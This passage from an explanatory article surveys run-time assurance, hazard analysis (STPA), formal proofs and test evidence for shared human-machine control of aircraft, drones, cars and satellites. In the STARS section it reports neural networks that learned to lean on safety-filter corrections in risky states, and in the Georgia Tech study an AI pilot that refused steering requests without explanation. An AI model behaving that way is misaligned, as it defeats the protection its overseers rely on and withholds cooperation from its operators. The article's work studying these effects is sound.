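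Delay matters much more in some of these forms than in others. An assistant who answers after 20 seconds may only delay a parked car, but a remote driver who steers using a picture half a second old may hit something. Remote operators also depend on what the vehicle sends them. If they can't see the vehicle directly or track it on radar, they can't tell a faulty position report from a correct one.

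The link to the pilot on the ground will sometimes fail, so Goodloe and colleagues want the vehicle to have a safe state it can reach alone. This is easy for NASA's space probes, which regularly lose contact, switch to a quiet mode and wait. Waiting is also easy for a Mars rover that moves only a few metres a day. A drone that loses contact over a town has to stay inside its geofence, avoid other aircraft and land somewhere chosen in advance. Building and assuring all of that may cost a manufacturer more than it saves by moving the pilot to the ground.

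### One person and many vehicles

The savings come mostly from having each person look after several vehicles. In an *m:N operation*, *m* people supervise *N* vehicles. In the NASA concept that Shively describes, a tactical operator is the pilot in command of several aircraft at once, and a fleet area manager oversees several such operators and their workload. The US FAA already allows some m:N operations with small drones, but Neogi and colleagues note that each one needs its own waiver. They expect approval to spread gradually from low-risk flights to more dangerous ones. They also warn that operators with too little to do respond slowly.

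A single driver is available just by staying awake, but an operator who serves several vehicles may be busy with one when another needs help. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes. One operator with ten vehicles is busy for a sixth of the time, so about one request in six has to wait. Pooling operators appears to solve this problem. If ten operators share 100 vehicles, each has the same workload as before, but all ten are busy for only about one request in 100,000.

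Sharing operators across all the vehicles shortens waits only if the vehicles get into difficulty independently. If something makes all 100 ask for help at once, ten operators can deal with ten vehicles every two minutes, so the last ten wait 18 minutes, as long as they would if each operator had a separate group of ten. A low average workload does not rule out this delay.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut caused a surge in these requests. A backlog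 built up, so some cars waited too long and added to the congestion.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. A late confirmation is a nuisance when it delays one car, but in a blackout it can delay many cars and block streets that fire engines need. Goodloe and colleagues use the term *criticality creep* for the way a function becomes critical as the operation around it grows.

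Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests for help instead of adding people to answer them, and it seems the better remedy because a company can't employ enough staff for its worst day and leave them idle on all the others. It also removes a human check, so Waymo has to show that the cars decide well enough without it. A drone operator has less leeway, because a taxi can wait 18 minutes at a junction but a drone that hovers that long may run out of battery. The number of vehicles per person should therefore depend on how many may need help at once and how long each can safely wait.

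### What people can do that the automation cannot

The major incidents that Neogi and colleagues cite suggest that people can be good recovery functions. Pilots resolved all of them, and the percentages given earlier, taken together, mean that about a quarter involved a malfunction for which nobody had written instructions. The evidence so far that people are slow, easily distracted and hard to reach comes largely from failures and from experiments in which the right response was already known.

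The data show that people regularly handle situations no designer would have included in an RTA system's coverage. The researchers selected incidents that ended well, so the data can't be used to estimate how often pilots succeed.

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. The crew had no procedure to follow because engineers had considered such a loss too unlikely. The crew and an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger steered the aircraft for about 40 minutes by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. It crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The NTSB later concluded from simulator trials that pilots could not be trained to land safely in that condition.

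The crew could improvise because they had time, an extra person to help and throttles that still worked. Even a resourceful pilot may have none of these when a rotor computer fails. Yet Neogi and colleagues think some of the new ways of sharing work with machines are likely to bring unpleasant surprises.

Designers can provide some of the time a person needs to take over by having the machine stabilise the vehicle before it hands over control. A drone that has lost a sensor can hover first, and a car can pull into a safe place. The machine handles what must be done in fractions of a second, and the person gets a problem that can wait a few minutes. An aeroplane in cruise can often hold its attitude and thrust while the pilots work out what has failed. This approach would have suited Air France 447, whose airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute.

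## Finding the hazards of shared and transferred control

A handover can go wrong even when the vehicle is stable and nothing has broken. Suppose a drone nears a no-fly zone, hovers and waits for its operator to decide what to do. The operator expects it to turn back by itself and attends to another drone, so the first drone hovers until its battery runs out and it falls. Or suppose both of them act. The drone turns round by itself, then receives the operator's command to turn round, and the second half-turn sends it back towards the zone.

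In *fault tree analysis*, a standard safety method, engineers start with an unwanted event and work backwards through the component failures that could combine to cause it. Neither accident has a failed component to put in the tree. Either the operator or the drone's program alone would have turned the drone back, but the tree would treat them as backups for each other, so that having both makes an accident less likely. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, call such cases hazards without failure. They add that the fault trees in aviation's 1996 safety assessment guide leave out people and software altogether.

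### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a four-step method that starts from control instead of failure. Thomas (2024), in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, explains that STPA treats accidents as a control problem, which includes component failures as well as design errors, flawed requirements and unsafe interactions.

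1. The analysts list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the *hazards* that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that causes a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Flying too low is a hazard. A mountain isn't, because the designer has no control over it.
2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of what it is controlling. A pilot's process model is a mental one, and the Lion Air crew's did not include MCAS.
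3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be missing when it is needed, present when it does harm, too early or too late, or too long or too short.
4. They write *loss scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could come about, and turn these into requirements.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that no command is unsafe in itself. The analysts must therefore always state the context. A pull-up saves an aircraft diving at a hill but endangers one flying just below another aircraft. The scenarios in the last step must also cover correct commands that never arrive or have no effect, such as the Ethiopian crew's attempt to trim by hand.

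### A pull-up that two controllers can command

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's commands at a time. That works badly when two controllers share a command, because a pilot who does not pull up is in no danger if the automatic recovery function does. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) therefore lists the possible combinations of which controllers give the command, and there are four for a pilot and a recovery function that can both command a pull-up.

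| Pilot pulls up | Recovery function pulls up | Unsafe when | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | There is a hill ahead | The aircraft is too slow for automatic recovery, and the pilot, who missed the alert, is waiting for it |
| Yes | No | The aircraft is upside down | The pilot is disoriented and has switched automatic recovery off |
| No | Yes | Another aircraft is just above | The map shows a hill in the wrong place, and the recovery function has no traffic data |
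| Yes | Yes | The control system adds the two commands together | Both react to the same hill, and the combined pull overstresses the aircraft |

The combination in each row is safe in other circumstances, and the first row describes nearly all of every flight. The table makes the analysts consider each combination, but they still have to think of the context that makes it dangerous.

A switch that passes on only one command, as F3269 requires, rules out the accident in the last row but allows a different one. The pilot may keep pulling throughout the automatic recovery, get control back when the aircraft has slowed in the climb, and stall it. To find problems like this, Kopeikin and colleagues also list the orders in which the two controllers can start and stop. Either controller's start or stop can come before the other's start or stop, which gives eight cases. In one of them, the recovery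 function stops pulling before the pilot starts, and the aircraft may hit a second ridge behind the first.

The lists grow quickly because $n$ controllers that can each give $m$ commands have $2^{nm}$ combinations, even without timing. Three controllers with four commands each have 4,096. The MIT group wrote an algorithm that starts with broad groups of combinations and automates part of the search. For instance, an analyst can first ask whether it is dangerous if nobody pulls up, and only if it is, consider who should have done so.

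### MIT's extension for teams

This search is part of *STPA-Teaming*, which Kopeikin developed at MIT in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. It looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The first row of the pull-up table is a gap and the last is an overlap. The stall and the second ridge are transfer problems. A mismatch would occur if only the pilot had the authority to pull up but only the machine had detected the hill.

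The extension is based on seven dimensions that describe how controllers can be related. Controllers may be people, machines or a mixture. One may supervise the other, or they may be peers. They may cooperate or compete, and each may be in contact with all the others, a few or none. Some exchange messages, while others can only watch or predict what their partner will do. Their roles may be fixed, changing or improvised. The same designers may have built them to work together, or they may meet for the first time in operation. This last difference matters on the road, where cars that have to cooperate may come from different companies, as *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) notes.

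Kopeikin and colleagues also name nine dynamics, meaning things that happen between controllers working together. Most of them came up in earlier examples.

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | A pilot and a dispatcher agree where to divert |
| Mutually closing control loops | A person identifies an object in the road and the car steers round it |
| Cognitive alignment | The captain and the autopilot have the same target altitude |
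| Shared authority | A pilot and a recovery function can both command a pull-up |
| Transfer of authority | A car hands the driving to a person |
| Dynamic authority | A drone may land without permission once an alert is urgent |
| Dynamic hierarchy | An agent that the pilot was supervising begins to supervise the pilot |
| Dynamic membership | A ground pilot joins a flight that needs more help |
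| Dynamic connectivity | A drone loses the link to its operator |

To see whether real designs have these features, the group classified 101 interactions from aerospace literature, ranging from drone light shows to single-pilot airliners. They found examples of all nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these dynamics than those already in service.

The researchers say that their sample is not representative. Neogi and colleagues explain that the MIT team came across most of the systems while reading about teaming. Papers on that subject are likely to describe ambitious ideas, and designers often drop features before a product enters service, so the survey cannot show how common these dynamics will become. Still, designers are proposing all of them, which is enough reason to include them in a hazard analysis.

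Kopeikin tried the extension on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the extension helps, since a second analysis by the method's inventor might well find something new using any method. A fairer test would have separate groups analyze the same system, some with the extension and some without it.

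### The neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applies ordinary STPA to a system with RTA. It analyzes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot and a test engineer.

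The analysis started from five losses, including injury, damage to the aircraft and failure to meet the test's aims. The six hazards range from flying too close to another aircraft to losing the recorded data. The control structure has the ground station at the top, then the lead, then the wingman, but all three can stop the test.

Inside the wingman, three protections overlap. The network sends its command to an RTA filter, which changes the command if necessary and passes it to a switch. The safety pilot's commands reach the same switch by a separate route.

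| Protection | What it watches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| RTA filter | Distance from the lead; the geofence | Adjusts the network's command |
| Envelope monitor | Limits on quantities such as airspeed, roll and angle of attack | Gives control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Distance and geofence, as a backup; jet wash; whether the lead is in sight | Takes control |

These protections can interfere with each other even when both work as designed. Suppose the filter commands a hard turn to avoid the lead, and the turn exceeds one of the envelope monitor's limits. The monitor then transfers control to the safety pilot in the middle of the turn, close to the lead. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to avoid collisions while keeping the aircraft within the monitor's limits.

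The pilot's request for control also goes through the envelope monitor, so a fault there could lock the pilot out. One requirement is therefore that a faulty monitor must hand control to the pilot by default and that the pilot must know about the fault. Other requirements deal with settings. Before someone switches the filter back on, the interface must check whether the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the geofence, because the filter may then have no safe command to give.

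The appendix lists 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous the design is, because 42 of the unsafe actions concern information from the lead to the wingman, and many of those repeat the same two problems, wrong data and missing data, for each quantity the lead reports. Engineers need a way to decide which items on such a list to deal with first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which the UK Civil Aviation Authority funded, offers one for electric aircraft that take off vertically.

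The list is also incomplete, and Hobbs and colleagues describe it as work in progress. It has no separate table for the pilot's request to take over, although it covers the monitor's failure to pass that request on. STPA examines signals systematically, but only those that analysts include in the analysis.

Some of the requirements would be hard to meet. One expects the safety pilot to end the test if they become distracted, but a distracted pilot is less likely to notice the problem. Another relies on the pilot to watch for the lead aircraft's jet wash, which the filter does not account for and could steer into while avoiding a collision. Relying on the pilot in these ways is reasonable in a daytime test flight with good weather and a trained pilot on board. An operational wingman would have no such pilot, so its designers would have to assign each of these jobs to something else.

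### Proving properties of a pilot and co-pilot

STPA produces a list of requirements but does not prove that a design meets them. Collins Aerospace and its partners tried to supply such a proof for a pilot working with an automated co-pilot. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models the two flying a tilt-rotor air taxi. The co-pilot warns the pilot about unreliable position sensors and suggests other places to land if the pilot calls off a landing, but the pilot always makes the final decision.

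The method divides the proof into two stages. In the first, engineers write down what each part of the team, including the pilot, *assumes* about its inputs and *guarantees* about its outputs. A program then checks whether the guarantees together imply the properties the engineers want the team to have. The researchers put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose a specification on a person, but a display can enforce some of them. For example, it can grey out the button for calling off a landing until the landing has begun.

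In the second stage, the engineers checked whether the co-pilot's software meets its own guarantees. They translated the software's rules into the language of a *model checker*, a program that searches a model's possible behaviour for a violation and produces an example if it finds one. They ran 24 checks for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing.

The work found nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, and one each in the requirements for the co-pilot and the pilot. One rule covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle go past its maximum. In the model of the pilot, the choice of a new landing site came one time step too late. One translation error was more worrying, because a variable of the wrong type made the checker "prove" properties that were false.

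Another error was a mismatch between the first-stage model and the actual software. In the model, the co-pilot checks that a sensor is reliable before recommending it, but the software did not make this check. The proof about the team was therefore valid for the modelled co-pilot but did not apply to the one the engineers had built.

### What a proof about a modelled pilot shows

Even with matching models, the result is conditional. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the team has the desired properties if both the software and the human meet their requirements. Their modelled pilot answers every warning about a sensor with "agree" or "disagree" exactly one time step later, so the proof does not cover a real pilot who misses one warning in 100.

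The proof is still useful because it replaces a vague reliance on the pilot with a statement that engineers can test. If pilots in a simulator answered 300 out of 300 warnings in time, the engineers could be 95% confident that the true miss rate under those conditions was below 1%. They could also find that no pilot can meet the proof's condition, and change the design.

A proved property may also leave a hazard in place. One of the team's nine properties is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. That protects the pilot's authority, but if the pilot is wrong, the aircraft keeps navigating with a bad sensor. The co-pilot's own test requires a sensor to roughly agree with at least one other, so two sensors with the same error would pass.

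The first version of the work did not yet cover late or missing answers from the pilot. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes how the team then added faults to the model, including a delayed pilot response, and analysed which properties still held. This *fault injection* is a better guide to real flights than a model of a perfect pilot, though the engineers still choose the faults. A late answer is easy to add, but a pilot who presses "agree" out of habit looks exactly like one who has checked.

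Neogi and colleagues also let the co-pilot learn how early a pilot wants a sensor warning, then proved all the requirements again for the co-pilot that resulted. They report that the pilot in the training was a script and that the learned threshold depended on the starting values. The proof therefore shows that this kind of learning can preserve the properties of the human-machine team, but it does not show that real pilots would like the warnings.

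### Scenarios that the model leaves out

A model checker cannot find a hazard that is missing from the model. To address this, Sun and Fleming's STPA+, developed at Iowa State University, uses the ideas of STPA to work out what the design must contain before anyone checks it.

Most safety rules limit what a vehicle does during a manoeuvre, such as how close it may come to another vehicle. Sun and Fleming's method also limits when an action may begin. It adds a *must-start* window, after which it is too late to begin, and a *must-not-start* window, in which beginning would be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 100 metres from the end of a merging lane and needs 3 seconds to merge. It has to start within 2 seconds. If the first safe opening in the traffic comes after 3 seconds, no starting time is safe, and the car needs another plan, such as braking.

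The same reasoning applies to a handover, and a designer can use it to find hazards without testing the system. If a driver must take over within 5 seconds but needs 7 to understand the situation, there is no safe moment to hand over, even if the car and the driver both perform well.

STPA+ also attaches assumptions to every limit. An electric aircraft may be able to hold a certain angle of descent only if its battery charge is above one threshold and the crosswind is below another. The landing site may also restrict the angle in normal operation but need a steeper one when it opens an emergency pad. A recovery function that engineers verified for the normal angle could then be wrong in an emergency, when the aircraft is most likely to use it.

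Sun and Fleming suggest using STPA+ to design run-time monitors for AI-based controllers. They go too far in saying that a controller built from their template, which has 33 main decisions and 12 supporting ones, would automatically address every dangerous scenario that does not involve a component failure. The template leaves out errors in the calculations themselves, and engineers still have to supply the limits and assumptions. If they do not know that jet wash can upset a wingman, they will leave it out of STPA+ as well.

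## Measuring whether the human-machine team is safer

A flight test can reveal a hazard that no analyst thought of, such as jet wash upsetting a wingman's aircraft. Tests can also measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether the protection works, whether people do their own part better or worse with it, and whether total risk falls.

Suppose that pilots of one type of aircraft face a dangerous situation 100 times in a million flying hours and fail to escape from 5% of them, causing five accidents. The manufacturer then adds automatic protection that handles 90% of these situations. Pilots come to rely on it, so they now fail in 20% of the ten cases it leaves to them, causing two accidents. Unnecessary recoveries by the protection cause four more, so the total rises from five accidents to six. If the pilots had stayed as alert as before, the total would have fallen to 4.5.

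### Assurance efficacy

Neogi and colleagues at NASA have proposed a measure called *assurance efficacy*, which is how much a particular mitigation, such as landing immediately, reduces a hazard's operational risk in a particular architecture. The architecture matters because the same landing reduces the risk less if the monitor takes longer to trigger it.

Neogi and colleagues warn that when two hazards occur together, adding up the risk reductions and choosing the mitigation with the larger total can be a mistake. Suppose a drone with a failing motor is over a crowd and drifting out of its permitted airspace. Engineers score each risk out of 10, and any score above 6 means that people could die.

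| Action | Risk to the crowd | Risk from leaving the airspace | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | none |
| Land on empty ground nearby | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Fly back to the launch point | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Flying back has the larger total, but people could still die. The scores only rank the risks, so a fall from 7 to 4 may be worth far more than a fall from 5 to 0. Adding expected deaths instead would avoid this problem, but Neogi and colleagues doubt that anyone can validate such estimates for aircraft still being designed, given rare events and unforeseen interactions.

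They therefore use the concept mainly to rank mitigations. They do not compare mitigations for different hazards, or two that reduce the same risk equally when one makes the hazard rarer and the other makes it less severe. Leaving these pairs unranked is honest, but it doesn't settle what to do when a drone has two problems.

### NASA's drone flights

NASA's small drone makes that decision using a fixed order of priority. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 115 test flights of the system, mostly on a drone with eight motors. Software that runs independently of the commercial autopilot watches for hazards and recommends a command for each.

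| Hazard | Command |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery flight time remain | Land immediately |
| The drone would cross a geofence if it lost power now | Land immediately |
| The pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| An obstacle is within 50 feet | Hover |
| The drone may go out of control | Nothing, assigned landing or immediate landing, depending on likelihood and harm |

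For the last hazard, the software predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the chance of a casualty from the number of people there, how sheltered they are and the force of the impact. If several commands conflict, an immediate landing takes priority, then an assigned landing, then hovering. A separate check confirms that the autopilot can carry out the chosen command.

Before the flights, the team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. Neogi and colleagues report that 472 of these were relevant failures, and that removing duplicates left 92. The team ran all 92, corrected the design errors they exposed and ran the tests again.

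In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software only recorded the commands it would have given. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could send those commands to the autopilot. The test range had no buildings or crowds, so the researchers added virtual ones. They also gave the software a constant strong wind as input, which made it treat loss of control as at least probable.

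On one flight, the drone hovered twice when it came too close to virtual buildings. It then approached a dense virtual crowd with a building still nearby, and the software correctly chose an assigned landing over hovering. Later, when the drone was between two buildings and above another crowd, the software chose an immediate landing. On a second flight, the software responded to six hazards. In a seventh event, the commercial autopilot reacted to a weak radio signal before the software did and headed for its own landing point. Ancel and colleagues have since begun to study how to coordinate independent decision-making functions on one aircraft.

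These flights are evidence that the software detects hazards and sends the intended command. They are much weaker evidence that the command leads to a safe outcome, because the pilot took back control soon after each response and the researchers did not set out to evaluate what the autopilot did next. For example, when an assigned landing takes priority over hovering, the drone has to fly on with a building less than 50 feet away, and the tests did not show whether it would have missed the building.

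Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual surroundings gave good *verification* but not full *validation*. The software met its specification, but it is still uncertain whether that specification suits a real city. They give no figure for the reduction in risk, which would have required comparing the drone with an unprotected one facing the same hazards.

### The Georgia Tech study

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech, made such a comparison in a simulator. Participants worked as intelligence analysts aboard an aircraft flown by an AI pilot. They had to identify ships off a coast while keeping the aircraft away from armed enemy ships, which damaged it if it came within range. Of the 27 participants in the analysis, 22 had never flown an aircraft.

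The AI pilot behaved in one of four ways:

- **Waypoint:** it flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it round enemy ships.
- **Collaborative:** it could refuse the participant's steering requests without explanation.
- **Collision avoidance:** it used barrier functions to keep out of range of enemy ships.
- **Search optimisation:** it suggested better search patterns, which the participant could accept or reject.

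Each participant tried all four with 10 slow ships and again with 20 faster ones, in a balanced order, for 216 trials in total. Comparing collision avoidance with the waypoint behaviour shows what run-time assurance (RTA) added.

With 10 ships, the aircraft took almost no damage under either behaviour. With 20, it took less damage with collision avoidance, but missions lasted longer. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues combined damage and time, weighted equally, into a score from 0 to 1 in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. The spread in the table is the range of the middle half of the scores.

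| Measure | Waypoint | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, 10 ships | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Spread of scores, 20 ships | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed a question about the situation, 20 ships | 70.3% | 44.4% |

With 20 ships, the protection therefore cut the spread by about two thirds. A smaller spread is useful if the analysts vary in skill, but the measure ignores the worst quarter of the scores, which matter most for safety. Sometimes the ships' danger zones left the barrier functions with no solution. The AI pilot then kept flying towards the enemy without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and steered away. The published plot for these trials shows five outlying damage scores caused by such failures and leaves out five extreme scores. An alarm and a simple backup manoeuvre would have been obvious improvements.

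The last row of the table suggests that people lost track of the situation when the machine avoided the ships for them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the researchers asked different questions in the two conditions. After a waypoint trial, a participant might have to say how many red ships had appeared. After a collision avoidance trial, they might have to say which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder. With 10 ships, awareness did not differ between the two behaviours.

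Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control display as much with the protection as without it. If their awareness did fall, they were taking in less of what they looked at, and a system that checks only where people look would miss that. Awareness with 20 ships was highest under search optimisation, where participants had to judge the machine's suggestions. This is consistent with the case for active monitoring, though the varying questions weaken this comparison too.

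In the study, doubling the number of ships and speeding them up raised reported mental demand by 9.9 points out of 100 and effort by 11.5. The AI pilot's behaviour made no significant difference to mental demand, physical demand, time pressure or effort. It did affect frustration, which was highest when it refused requests without explanation. Heart rate variability showed no clear relationship with either the number of ships or the AI pilot's behaviour.

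Agbeyibor and colleagues also did not find that trust, awareness or the amount of interaction predicted a participant's results. Participants who reported more mental demand tended to take longer over their missions, with a correlation of 0.37. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of that size among 27 people would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, so the link is less certain than the reported value suggests.

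### When people prefer a system that is no safer

Participants' opinions are easier to collect than accident rates, but the two can differ. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) compared full human control of a legged robot with shared control. Nine of ten participants preferred shared control for long periods of work, and participants had to intervene less when using it. Safety did not improve significantly, but there was little room for improvement because the robot never touched an obstacle in either condition.

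In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), 20 people steered a telepresence robot using a virtual-reality headset. Blending their commands with the machine's and switching control between person and machine gave similar outcomes, and people felt about equally in control with both methods. Another eight people could not finish both tasks without removing the headset, so the result applies only to people who could keep it on.

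Self-reported workload needs similar care. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated* (2024), participants reported less workload when the robot did more. But their performance at tapping a rhythm at the same time, which should have improved if they had attention to spare, did not, and their pupils showed no clear change. A designer who wants to know whether an operator could cope with an emergency should therefore test the operator in a simulated one.

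### Satellites controlled by neural networks

The US Air Force's STARS programme (Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space) is building an interface for people who supervise satellites flown by neural networks. Operators can rank the safety constraints, change their limits or switch some of them off, and a timeline is meant to show when and why the RTA intervened. An operator who switches off the wrong constraint could undo the protection. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports no results from human operators and leaves a study with experienced operators to future work.

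The programme found that protection can make a machine controller worse. Some networks learned to control a satellite while run-time assurance (RTA) corrected their unsafe commands. Unless the training penalised these corrections, the networks came to depend on them in risky states instead of learning safe behaviour. If the protection then failed, such a network would be more dangerous than engineers would expect from its record. Engineers should therefore also test the controller in a simulator with the protection off.

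### The X-62A

The best-known flights in which people served as the safeguard for an AI flying the aircraft are those of the X-62A, a modified F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between AI agents, and they never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base also states that the pilots did not have to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024 the aircraft flew with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, on board, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

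This record is good but short. If each flight had a 13% chance of needing a takeover, 21 flights in a row without one would still happen about one time in 20. The flights also tested several agents. The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that the aircraft's safety trip system allows the team to update an agent and fly it again within hours. That makes research faster, but the agents changed between flights, so the 21 flights cannot count as 21 trials of the same controller.

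Because the pilots never needed to take over, the flights also did not test how often they would have succeeded in rescuing the aircraft. Officials declined to say how many dogfights the AI won, so the public record does not show how well it fought either.

### How many hours are enough

The same reasoning applies to rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

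$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. If one failure occurs during the test, they need over 50% more hours to reach the same conclusion.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure |
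|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The third row is the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure on an airliner. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 30 years to reach 30 million hours. The flights would also have to include the conditions in which the software is likely to fail.

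Showing that total risk has fallen is harder still, because it requires a comparison. Suppose aircraft without the protection have one accident in 100,000 hours and the protection halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4.5 million hours with the protection and as many without it. They would expect nearly 70 accidents in total. No responsible manufacturer would run that experiment, although accident records may supply the data years later.

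### Simulation, proof and separate tests

Engineers can avoid most of these hours by testing the parts separately. Suppose they fly the complex function for 3,000 hours without a dangerous error, then put the protection through 30,000 dangerous situations without a failure. This gives upper bounds of one error in 1,000 hours and one failure in 10,000 situations. Multiplying these gives an upper bound of one dangerous error that the protection fails to stop in 10 million hours, with at least 90% confidence. The engineers need 3,000 hours of flying instead of 30 million, plus a large set of tests that can mostly run in simulation.

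Multiplying how often the primary controller gets into danger by how often the protection fails is valid only if the test situations resemble real ones and the controller and protection fail independently. Testing them separately can't show independence, because it never exposes both to the same cause of failure. If the primary controller is a person, engineers also have to measure how often that person gets into danger with the protection installed, since someone who trusts it may take more risks.

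Simulation lets researchers test thousands of dangerous situations that would be too expensive or deadly to stage. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that points a small satellite's sensor while keeping it away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the satellite's type of processor and eight that added its control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands, and showed that it was sending them too often for the satellite to settle.

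In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had in all three kinds of test. The match was close partly because Hobbs and colleagues reran the tests after the flight from the satellite's actual starting position. The match shows that the models were accurate, but a forecast made before the flight would have been less exact. Hobbs and colleagues left the performance of the satellite's RTA to a later paper. Pointing a satellite is a fairly predictable problem, and simulation may be less accurate for other problems. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported some differences from simulation on the X-62A's first AI flights, but no major problems.

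A mathematical proof can cover more cases than any number of simulations. In the STARS programme, researchers proved that a network would always dock one satellite with another without crashing, from any starting point within a set region. But the proof covered motion in only two dimensions, and Hobbs and colleagues say that current methods are limited to the inputs and outputs of small networks and to fairly simple motion. Engineers still need flight tests to check the model behind the proof.

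None of these methods can show how people will behave after a year with a system that has never failed them. The Georgia Tech sessions lasted two and a half hours, and participants had reason to be wary because they saw the protection fail at times. An operator whose system fails once in 10,000 hours may never see a failure. Manufacturers therefore have to keep measuring in service, recording how often people get into danger, how often they override the protection and how quickly they respond in surprise drills.

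## Writing the architecture into consensus standards and gaining approval

Before a manufacturer can collect records in service, it has to persuade a regulator to let the aircraft fly. Modern aviation rules often state only the required outcome. Industry committees work out in detail how a design can achieve it and publish their answers as *consensus standards*.

### How a standard becomes usable in certification

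A consensus standard is not law. Since 2017, US rules for small aeroplanes have mostly described safe outcomes. ASTM's white paper *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (2025) explains the layers beneath those rules. The table applies these layers to the air taxi that lands beside a wall.

| Layer | Question it answers | Air taxi example |
|---|---|---|
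| Certification basis | What outcome is safe? | Equipment works safely in all the conditions approved for the aircraft |
| Means of compliance | What must the design do to achieve it? | The monitor acts early enough to keep the taxi 100 feet from the wall |
| Methods of compliance | How will the manufacturer show this? | Simulated landings with the worst possible commands, then flight tests |

Consensus standards belong in the middle layer only once the regulator accepts them. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the FAA accepted some parts of ASTM's specification for small aeroplanes unchanged and others only with its own additional provisions. Under ASTM (2022), which covers uncrewed aircraft, applicants are to ask their aviation authority how they may use the specification. They may also propose a different means of compliance, but they must get it accepted.

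An FAA software specialist helped revise F3269, but that does not commit the FAA to accepting it for a particular aircraft. A manufacturer should therefore agree on its use with the regulator before building anything. Some manufacturers may not need F3269. The white paper suggests that a record of safe flying hours could be enough for a small drone in separate airspace, while larger aircraft that share airspace need flight tests, formal assurance and operating limits.

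### What F3269 requires

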